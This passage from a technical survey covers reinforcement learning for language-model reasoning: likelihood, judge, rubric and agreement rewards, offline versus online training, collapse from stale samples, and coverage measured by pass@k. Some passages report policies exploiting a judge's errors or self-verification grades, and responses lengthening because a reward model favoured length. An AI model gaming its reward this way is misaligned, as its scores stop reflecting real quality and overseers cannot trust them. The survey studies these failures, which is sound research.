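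Two later studies offer a way to reconcile these results. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether reward errors across a batch of questions have a component in common. If the reward favors the wrong answer "10 cents" on one question and "42" on another, the two updates may push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, whereas errors that share a direction add up. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to updates that share a direction across problems. In its experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse also became worse with more training problems. In the extreme case, which the paper cites from earlier work, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

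*Dual Consensus* (2026) uses a two-stage vote, with an explorer stage meant to counter a false consensus. A more basic remedy is to have the model check its answers instead of counting them. He and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The model graded its own solutions, and this worked much better than an entropy reward. The grades became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. He and colleagues note that DeepSeek also used self-verification as a reward for DeepSeekMath-V2. The approach depends on answers being easier to check than to write, which is true of arithmetic but less obviously true of essays.

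### Comparison with likelihood rewards

The costs below are for eight samples per question, on top of writing the samples themselves:

| Reward | What it needs | Extra work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Reference answer | 8 passes over the reference answer | Chains of thought vanish on long answers |
| Judge, single answers | Capable judge | 8 written judgments | Policy exploits the judge's errors |
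| Judge, all pairs | Capable judge | 56 written judgments | The same |
| Rubric | Judge and criteria | 8 judgments, or about 60 if the judge checks each item separately | Long answers with more false claims |
| Agreement in meaning | Answers that can be grouped | Up to 28 comparisons by a small model | Wrong majorities grow |
| Confidence | Nothing | Almost none | Repetition or very short answers |

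Likelihood rewards have an advantage on hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong, a judge that marks them right or wrong gives each one a zero, and an agreement reward reinforces the most common error. A likelihood reward can still favor the chain that made the reference answer most likely. A rubric that gives partial credit can also separate the wrong answers, if some meet more criteria than others.

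The judge has the advantage on easy questions with long answers because it can give high scores to eight good explanations even when they are all worded differently.

Chains of thought can still shrink when a judge replaces a likelihood reward. A judge that grades only the final answer rewards reasoning only if it improves that answer, so the reward does not encourage reasoning in a policy that can write an acceptable paragraph without it. The chains in the Netflix moderation tasks became shorter without any likelihood reward. Designers who switch to a judge therefore still need to track chain length during training and test whether the answers get worse without the chains.

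## Optimising the reward offline or online

A designer who has chosen a reward must still decide when the policy writes the chains that the reward scores. In online training, it writes new chains after every update to its weights. In offline training, it writes them all beforehand:

1. The starting policy writes several chains for every question.
2. The reward scores each chain.
3. A program filters the chains by score, weights them or arranges them in pairs.
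4. The policy trains on the result, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

Semi-online training repeats these steps, generating new chains after every $s$ updates. The regimes differ only in $s$, which is 1 for online training and infinite for offline training.

### Filtering, weighting and pairing

Write $y$ for a sampled output and $\pi_0$ for the policy that wrote it. Filtered fine-tuning keeps the outputs whose reward reaches a threshold $c$ and makes them more likely:

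$$\max_\theta \sum_{i:\,R(y_i)\geq c} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

STaR works this way. All the outputs it keeps count equally.

Reward-weighted likelihood uses every output, with a weight $g$ that grows with the reward:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i g(R(y_i))\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compares a better output $y^+$ with a worse one $y^-$ for the same question and minimises

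$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss starts at 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the better output's log-probability by 5 and lowered the worse one's by 5, the loss is 0.31. Unlike filtering, DPO pushes directly against bad outputs. But it ignores the size of the difference, so a gap that is only noise in the reward counts as much as a large one. With a likelihood reward, a designer should therefore discard pairs with nearly equal scores.

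With a likelihood reward, the policy writes a reasoning chain but no answer, so the designer must also choose whether to add the reference answer to the training text. Training on the chain alone reinforces only the reasoning. If the reference answer is appended, the policy is also trained to imitate it, with the same weight as the chain.

### The target of reward weighting

With enough samples, the weighted sum approaches an average over everything $\pi_0$ could write. For one question, training then maximises

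$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,g(y)\log \pi(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile (2025), in *RoiRL*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $\pi_0(y)g(y)/\pi(y) = \lambda$, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)g(y)$. With the weight $g = \exp(R/\beta)$, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}$$

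Online training with a drift penalty has the same target. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. In principle, a designer can therefore get the effect of penalised reinforcement learning from weighted fine-tuning.

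Suppose the policy is equally likely to write three chains, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1:

| Chain | Starting share | Reward | Weight | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| B | 33% | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| C | 33% | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |

With $\beta = 10$, the shares would be 30%, 33% and 37%. With $\beta = 0.1$, chain C would get more than 99.99%, so weighting would be almost the same as keeping only the best chain.

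If we add a chain D with a reward of 5 that the policy writes 1% of the time, the formula gives D a target share of about 29%. But eight samples miss D 92% of the time, and D then has zero weight in the training sum. A policy that fitted those samples perfectly would never write D. A real model might still make D more likely if it resembles C, but D's own reward would have no influence. Offline training therefore depends heavily on coverage, which is how much probability the starting model gives to good chains.

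When $\beta = 1$, the log-probability reward weights each chain by the probability of the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, the target is then the distribution of chains the starting policy would have written given that the reference answer followed. On long answers, however, this setting puts too much weight on the highest-scoring chain. For four chains with log-probabilities of −120, −125, −130 and −139, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. With $\beta = 10$, the weights are 47%, 29%, 17% and 7%. The program must also normalise the weights for each question to sum to 1, because a raw weight of $e^{-120}$ would effectively remove the question from training.

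Repeating the procedure sharpens the target further. Arzhantsev and colleagues show that the weights from successive rounds multiply. If the rewards in the table stayed the same, a second round would move the shares to about 2%, 12% and 87%, the same as a single round with half the $\beta$. Each round therefore allows more drift from the original model, unless the designer raises $\beta$ or keeps the original model as the reference.

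DPO uses the same target. When the expression for $R$ is applied to two outputs and subtracted, the term $\beta\log Z$ cancels, which leaves the difference inside the loss. Regression methods keep the size of the reward as well. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, minimise

$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \big(R(y) - \hat V\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V = \beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R(y_i)/\beta}$$

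For the three chains, $\hat V$ is 1.31, so the loss is minimised when their log-probabilities change by −1.31, −0.31 and +0.69, which gives exactly the shares in the table. The regression loss also has zero gradient once the policy reaches the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

### What goes stale

Offline samples show what the starting policy would write. After a few hundred updates, the policy makes new mistakes that the samples don't contain, and training still corrects old mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

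The standard correction multiplies each sample's effect by an importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For long chains, these weights become extreme. The weight of a 500-token chain is about 145 if every token has become 1% more probable, and about 0.007 if every token has become 1% less probable. A few samples then dominate the update. Training programs therefore often compute the weight for each token separately and cap it, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

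A likelihood reward goes stale too, because it measures how much a chain helped a particular model predict the reference answer, and a later model may no longer need a step that the earlier one did. A verifier's verdict on an old chain, by contrast, stays correct. In *NOVER*, a separate scoring model supplied the reward. When it stayed frozen, some runs produced ever longer, garbled chains, and in others the chains shrank to a keyword or two. The full method moves the scoring model's weights 10% of the way towards the policy's every 100 updates. This alone made training much more stable but didn't prevent every failure. Runs lasted more than 200,000 steps only after the researchers also gave badly formatted outputs no credit and rewarded chains that were both shorter and better than others.

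A frozen scorer doesn't always fail, since Gurung and Lapata trained their story planner with one. But rescoring stored chains takes little compute, because the policy doesn't have to write anything new. A designer without enough compute to generate new chains can still update the scores of the stored ones, though this doesn't add any chains missing from the stored set.

### Experiments on how often to refresh

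Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the regimes most directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on open-ended requests. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The open-ended requests were 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model trained to predict human preferences scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst. The first two score columns below show accuracy on mathematics, and the last two show scores on open-ended requests with GPT-4o as the judge.

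| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
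| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. On the open-ended prompts, an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. The problem may be repeated prompts as well as old samples, because 32 updates cover all 1,000 prompts. An interval of 10 lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points with GPT-4o as the judge, but by less than one point with an older GPT-4 judge.

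The open-ended results are more relevant to free-form answers, but they do not involve a likelihood reward, and no person graded the responses. Responses grew longer during online training because the reward model scored longer ones higher. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score to limit this. Online training on open-ended prompts alone reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 35.0%. Mixing in mathematics questions raised it to 57.3% and raised the AlpacaEval score to 65.6.

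DPO's reference model can also become outdated. In the mathematics runs, response lengths could collapse when the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell as well. Updating the reference model together with the sampler reduced this risk.

The benefit of refreshing could come from getting new samples or from having a better model write them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, separate these explanations. Their method, SePT, trains a model on all its own responses without any reward. It samples at a lower temperature early on, which favors tokens the model already prefers. All the students below began as the same 7B Qwen mathematics model and trained on fresh responses in every round:

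| Who wrote the responses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The student itself, as it improved | 65.0% |
| The starting model, frozen | 40.7% |
| A model already trained with SePT, frozen | 64.9% |

In the SePT experiments, fresh samples from an old model did not help. Samples from a better frozen model helped as much as the student's own, so the benefit depended on which model wrote the responses rather than on whether it was the current policy. When training continued from the already trained model, a frozen generator reached 66.0% and an updated one 67.8%, which suggests that updating the generator matters most while the policy is improving quickly. SePT uses no reward, so these results don't show how updating the generator interacts with one.

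### When offline training does well

RoiRL shows that repeated rounds of offline training can beat an online method while using less compute. Arzhantsev and colleagues had each model write 10 responses to each of 400 mathematics problems and used majority voting as the reward. They trained each model on these responses for three passes, then sampled new responses, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they trained the same models online with GRPO and the same kind of reward. The table shows the accuracy of single sampled answers on 100 other problems.

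| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Phi-4-mini 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| Online GRPO | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| RoiRL, exponential weights | 60.4% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| RoiRL, filtering | 58.7% | 51.1% | 37.6% |

One round of RoiRL took 1.8 hours with filtering and 2.5 hours with exponential weights, compared with 4.7 hours for one pass of online training. Separating sampling from training allows larger batches, and filtering also leaves less text to train on.

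Some of the gain in accuracy comes from making the model more certain. RoiRL reduced the entropy of Qwen's outputs almost to zero, so a single sample became nearly as good as a vote. But Qwen's accuracy with ten-sample voting also rose from 52% to 69%, so it learned to do more than repeat its initial majority answers. The two versions of RoiRL had nearly the same target, because with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a majority answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other, which is almost the same as filtering out the others. The gap between the two versions on Phi-4-mini probably reflects implementation details or chance.

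Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, works offline on single reasoning steps. Its usual abbreviation, DAPO, also belongs to an unrelated online method. The procedure for mathematics was:

1. The starting model wrote 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. The researchers kept six per problem, with as even a mix of right and wrong as possible.
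2. The model completed each solution 16 times from every intermediate step. The share of correct completions estimated the chance of success from that point.
3. A second model, called a critic, learned to predict these chances.
4. The critic scored alternative next steps, and its score minus the average for the alternatives gave each step's advantage $\hat A$.
5. The policy learned by regression to change each step's log-probability by $\hat A/\beta$, with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.02.

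The critic stays fixed while the policy trains, which avoids the instability of training both together. To reduce the effect of the critic's errors, Liu and colleagues used only the points where the best and worst next steps differed by at least 0.1. Accuracy on MATH rose from 49.4% to 53.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 83.4% to 84.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Another Llama-based model went from 41.9% to 46.9% after one round of the whole procedure and to 50.5% after a second. Results on other tests were mixed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 2.9 points on one of them.

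Liu and colleagues prove that each round improves the policy if the advantages are exact and every possible step has some chance of appearing in the training data. No real dataset meets the second condition, for the same reason that chain D got no weight. *Advantage Matching* (2026) also objects that improvement isn't guaranteed in general.

This takes a lot of compute. If each solution had ten steps, the completions alone would number 7.2 million. A likelihood reward could avoid them, because the program can compute the likelihood of the reference answer directly after any step. But this score measures how much the unfinished reasoning already helps, and a good first step may not help until later.

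Ritter and colleagues' regression method, OAPL, also learns from old samples. On mathematics, OAPL beat a GRPO version whose samples were at most one update old, even though they refreshed OAPL's sampler only every 50 updates. Training also stayed stable when they refreshed it every 100 updates. For code, they had a 14B model write eight answers per problem, trained it on those answers for about 400 updates, then had it write new answers to 4,000 problems and trained it again. The model used about 200,000 samples to match DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO and used 650,000. They reported whichever of four checkpoints scored best on the test problems, which slightly inflates the result.

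OAPL may tolerate old samples because its loss compares the current policy with the one that generated them. Those samples are therefore valid data for its regression, whereas GRPO's gradient assumes that they came from the current policy. However, all these successes used answers that a program could check or count. Foster and colleagues trained offline on general text and concluded that they might need online exploration.

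### When old samples cause collapse

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how long GRPO can go without a refresh if nothing corrects for old samples. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH and got the same results with both. The table shows how many updates passed before the reward suddenly dropped.

| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
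|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs with a product of up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and those at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. The time until collapse depends only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubles the time, so an unstable run with a lower rate can look stable for longer before it collapses.

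These thresholds don't carry over to other setups. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K with capped importance weights. Refreshing every 96 updates was safe, although the product was about 75 times the largest that Song and colleagues found stable. With a refresh every 192 updates, accuracy reached about 81%, then fell sharply within ten updates in all three runs, just before the refresh was due. A 7B model failed after only about 120 updates.

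Pan prevented the collapse of the 1.5B model by sampling at a temperature of 0.8 while still training the policy at 1. With a refresh every 192 updates, final accuracy was 86%, the same as with a refresh every 96 updates and sampling at 1. Lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse but lowered accuracy by three to seven points. Sampling at a lower temperature produces less varied chains, though, and temperatures below 0.8 did no more to prevent collapse.

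Better corrections can extend the safe interval between refreshes. With samples 16 updates old, the method in *GAC* (2026) scored 53.7% on Qwen3-8B, against 53.8% with fresh samples, while earlier corrections lost four to five points. *COPC* (2026) reports stable training with samples up to 64 updates old. But a setup can perform well and still be close to failure. In *Probe the Harness* (2026), PPO-style clipping reached 74 to 78% accuracy with a refresh every 64 updates, but only 10 to 28% with a refresh every 96.

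### Choosing a regime and a refresh interval

Starting with offline training takes the least compute, because the policy writes each chain only once. The designer can also score the stored chains with several rewards before choosing one. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that offline training is also more stable and generates text faster, because sampling and training do not have to alternate. Offline training suits a first round, or a task on which the starting model already writes good chains fairly often. It also limits reasoning collapse. If the reward favors short chains, one offline round can reinforce nothing shorter than the shortest chains already sampled, whereas each new round of sampling from the updated policy lets the chains get shorter again.

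Semi-online training is the best default when the policy needs to improve well beyond its starting point. It usually generates as many chains as online training, but it saves time because some machines can generate the next batch while others train, without waiting for the slowest chain. COPC's training steps were about 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO's. However, discarding stale samples would remove long chains disproportionately and might push the policy towards shorter reasoning. In *DORA* (2026), samples that were one update old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for fresh ones, because long responses are more likely to finish after an update. The older samples were no less accurate on problems of equal difficulty.

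Fully online training is worth the extra compute when the reward changes with the policy, when short tests show that older samples do harm, or when the designer needs a reference run. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) reduces the compute with a hybrid method that estimates $\hat V$ once for each question from offline samples, so online training needs only one response per question.

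The experiments suggest this procedure for choosing the interval:

1. **Run a short online reference.** Use the planned learning rate and track the reward on newly written chains for held-out questions, along with chain length. Scores on stored samples can't show that the current policy has failed.
2. **Try a few longer intervals.** For free-form answers, 5 and 10 updates are sensible first values, given the instability at 100 on open-ended prompts.
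3. **Find the limit and stay below it.** Take the largest stable product of interval and learning rate, and use about half. Doubling the interval later then means halving the learning rate.
4. **Test for long enough.** In the experiments of Song and colleagues, a run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ failed after 320 updates, so a pilot of 200 would have looked safe. The chosen setting needs a trial as long as the planned training.
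5. **Watch the gap between policy and sampler.** In Pan's 1.5B experiments on GSM8K, the KL divergence per token passed 1 in every run that collapsed at an interval of 192, but stayed at or below 0.25 in runs made stable by cooling or a lower learning rate. Refreshing early when it reaches about 0.2 would be a reasonable rule there, though Pan didn't test one, and its early growth did not predict which runs would fail.
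6. **Refresh the scores too.** With a likelihood reward, rescore stored chains whenever the scoring model changes, and compare the new ranking with the old. If the order of the chains has changed for many questions, the old scores are no longer a reliable basis for training.

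## Exploring different chains of thought

However often a designer refreshes the samples, training can only reinforce chains of thought that the policy writes. Suppose it writes a good chain once in 1,000 tries. The chance that at least one good chain appears in 16 samples is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, all 16 chains are bad, so even a perfect reward has nothing good to reinforce, and reinforcing the best of them may not lead to a good one. The policy would have to write 693 chains to have a 50% chance of producing at least one good chain.

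### Coverage and pass@k

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes coverage, the probability a model assigns to good chains of thought and answers, as necessary and sufficient for success in both post-training and picking the best of many samples. It also warns that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of later performance.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all good chains, so researchers estimate coverage with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

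$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice $p$ is unknown. From $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, the unbiased estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 successes in 16 attempts, pass@4 is 45%. Putting $p = 2/16$ into the first formula gives 41%. This shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average.

Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. In this example, the first two columns show the chance that one attempt is right:

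| | Question A | Question B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly triples single-attempt accuracy but loses question B altogether.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a multiple-choice test with five options, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 97%. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if a judge also approves its chain of thought. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass rates at large $k$ as a natural but imperfect proxy for coverage.

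### Estimating coverage without a verifier

For free-form answers, the closest substitute is a pass mark, such as counting an answer as a success if a judge finds that it meets every essential item in a rubric. The formulas above then apply unchanged. Another option is max@k, which *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the highest reward among $k$ generations.

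Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers also favors answers that the judge has overrated. If 128 answers are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top answer will score about 2.6 points above the average. A second judge should therefore rescore that answer.

A designer who has a reference answer but no judge can average the answer's probability over $k$ chains, as JEPO's multi-sample bound does, and compare the logarithm of that average with the log-probability for a single chain. If the logarithm of the average is much higher, a few chains are much better than the rest. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a large gap on MATH but not on proofs.

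Counting answers that differ in meaning measures diversity but not quality, because nonsensical answers can also differ in meaning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore used GPT-4.1-mini to judge both quality and diversity on argumentative essays, creative writing and brainstorming.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Reinforcement learning might give a model reasoning it lacked, or concentrate probability on good chains the model could already write, which researchers call sharpening. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* to explain how a model can improve by training on its own outputs, even though this adds no information. They argue that models are often better at judging responses than at finding good ones. For example, a model can easily compute the probability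 of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case.

In Huang and colleagues' theory, sharpening moves probability towards responses that the model itself scores highly. They prove that fine-tuning on the best of several samples is optimal in a worst-case sense if the starting model has enough coverage. They also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without that coverage, so the theory doesn't limit reinforcement learning to what the model already does well.

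The best-known evidence for such a limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B starting model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

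Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K questions that each model solved and found that lucky guesses don't explain this result. The starting model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. The starting model also solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every $k$.

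Later studies mostly agree about ordinary training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before a short training run and right after it. The starting model solved all of them within 64 samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting points. Problems that one model got wrong in all eight tries and the other solved contributed at most 2.1 points to the net gain. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more often.

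Making a model's likely responses even likelier doesn't reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this with power sampling, which needs no training. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. They then let the starting model write each AIME solution but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, so higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage as much as it did in the trained model.

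The clearest evidence of new ability comes from a controlled experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

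On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could solve occasionally. Training on problems far beyond the model's ability didn't produce these gains. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when simple problems in that setting made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

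Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the two sides, because standard mathematics and code tests resemble material that large models have already seen in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, instead blame supervised fine-tuning, because they found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained model but lowered it slightly after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still lost coverage. The two results may differ because of the pretraining data, or because Bansal, Mohri and colleagues counted 32 attempts instead of hundreds.

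Other reports of large gains are less secure. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) re-examined a finding by Wen and colleagues that reinforcement learning brings lasting gains when a judge also checks the chains. Training seemed to add 36 points at 192 attempts when the prompt suppressed the starting model's reasoning. When the prompt allowed reasoning, two trained versions led by 10 and 2 points, neither a statistically significant difference. ProRL reports that much longer training on many subjects keeps raising pass@k. But when Yang tested its successor on physics at the token limit used in training, the whole gain came from finishing answers within that limit.

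A designer should therefore expect reinforcement learning mainly to make a model produce good chains of thought more often, and only slightly to extend the range of problems it can solve beyond those it already solves sometimes. The evidence for this comes only from questions whose answers a program can check.

### More and longer samples

If 1 in 1,000 sampled chains is good, the chance that a group contains at least one good chain is 6% with 64 samples, 23% with 256, and 64% with 1,024. But larger groups don't find more good chains for the same compute, because 1,024 samples contain about one good chain on average whether they all answer one question or are spread over 64 equally hard questions.

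Experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a blog post about their study, Bansal and colleagues compared 5 and 64 chains per question, including on questions the starting model rarely solved. Both settings ended at about the same accuracy, and 5 chains used less compute early on. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 chains to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

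Choosing questions of the right difficulty helps more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend selecting questions that the model fails on one attempt but solves within $k$ attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

A token limit can also cut off good chains before they reach an answer. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models in Yang's study finished only 12 to 65% of their physics solutions. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained model scored 68% and the starting model 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80%. These experiments all used checkable answers, but truncated chains are a problem for any reward.

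### Rewarding the best of a group

Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so it can favor a policy that always writes mediocre answers over one that occasionally writes an excellent one. Pass@k training rewards a group if any of its attempts succeeds. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that this only changes the weight of each question:

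$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The factor in front is $k$ times the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail. For $k = 8$, its values are:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Weight of the question |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 |

Training thus concentrates on hard questions and gives almost no weight to easy ones. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this reward made a model explore more varied outputs, which improved its ability to exploit what it found. But the policy still learns nothing if no attempt succeeds.

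Judges and rubrics give graded scores, so max@k, the expected best score among k sampled chains, is the natural objective. One unbiased way to train on it is to give each chain an advantage equal to the group's best reward minus the best reward among the other chains. If four chains score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the first receives 0.4 and the rest receive 0. Unlike an ordinary group advantage, this doesn't penalize the two weakest chains, which helps preserve alternatives. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) also derives an unbiased gradient estimate for max@k with graded rewards.

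Max@k has the drawback of giving all the credit to a single answer, which a noisy judge may have overrated. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* also finds that learning for max@k is in general $k$ times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Maximising $\log p$ has a similar effect, because its gradient combines those of pass@k for every $k$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

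*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective with right-or-wrong rewards and suggests that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from the choice of objective. JEPO's multi-sample bound approximates the same objective, where success means writing the reference answer. Tang and colleagues used JEPO to train models on proofs, so there is at least some evidence for this approach on free-form answers. Pass@k training, however, needs a verifier or a pass mark.

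### Hints from reference answers

If a hint raises the chance of a good chain from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a group of 16 chains contains at least one good chain 81% of the time. An earlier method, STaR, used known answers as hints for questions the model got wrong. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) samples some chains from the question alone and others from the question and reference answer together. Sampling this way needs no verifier, so a designer can use it for free-form answers.

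Hints are risky with a likelihood reward because a policy that can see the reference answer can copy it into the chain, which makes the answer very probable without any reasoning. The program should at least discard chains that share long passages with the reference answer. Even a chain that doesn't copy the answer may depend on having seen it, and the policy may almost never write such a chain without the hint.

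Helping models with questions they struggle to solve has had mixed results when the answers can be checked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find questions near or beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Pass@256 may have risen because the teacher supplies reasoning from outside the model. Yang instead tried five ways of giving an 8B model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. On new problems, none did measurably better than plain reinforcement learning, although the experiment was small.

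### Training earlier in pretraining

A model that has not yet settled into one style of solution might explore more widely. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens, it matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

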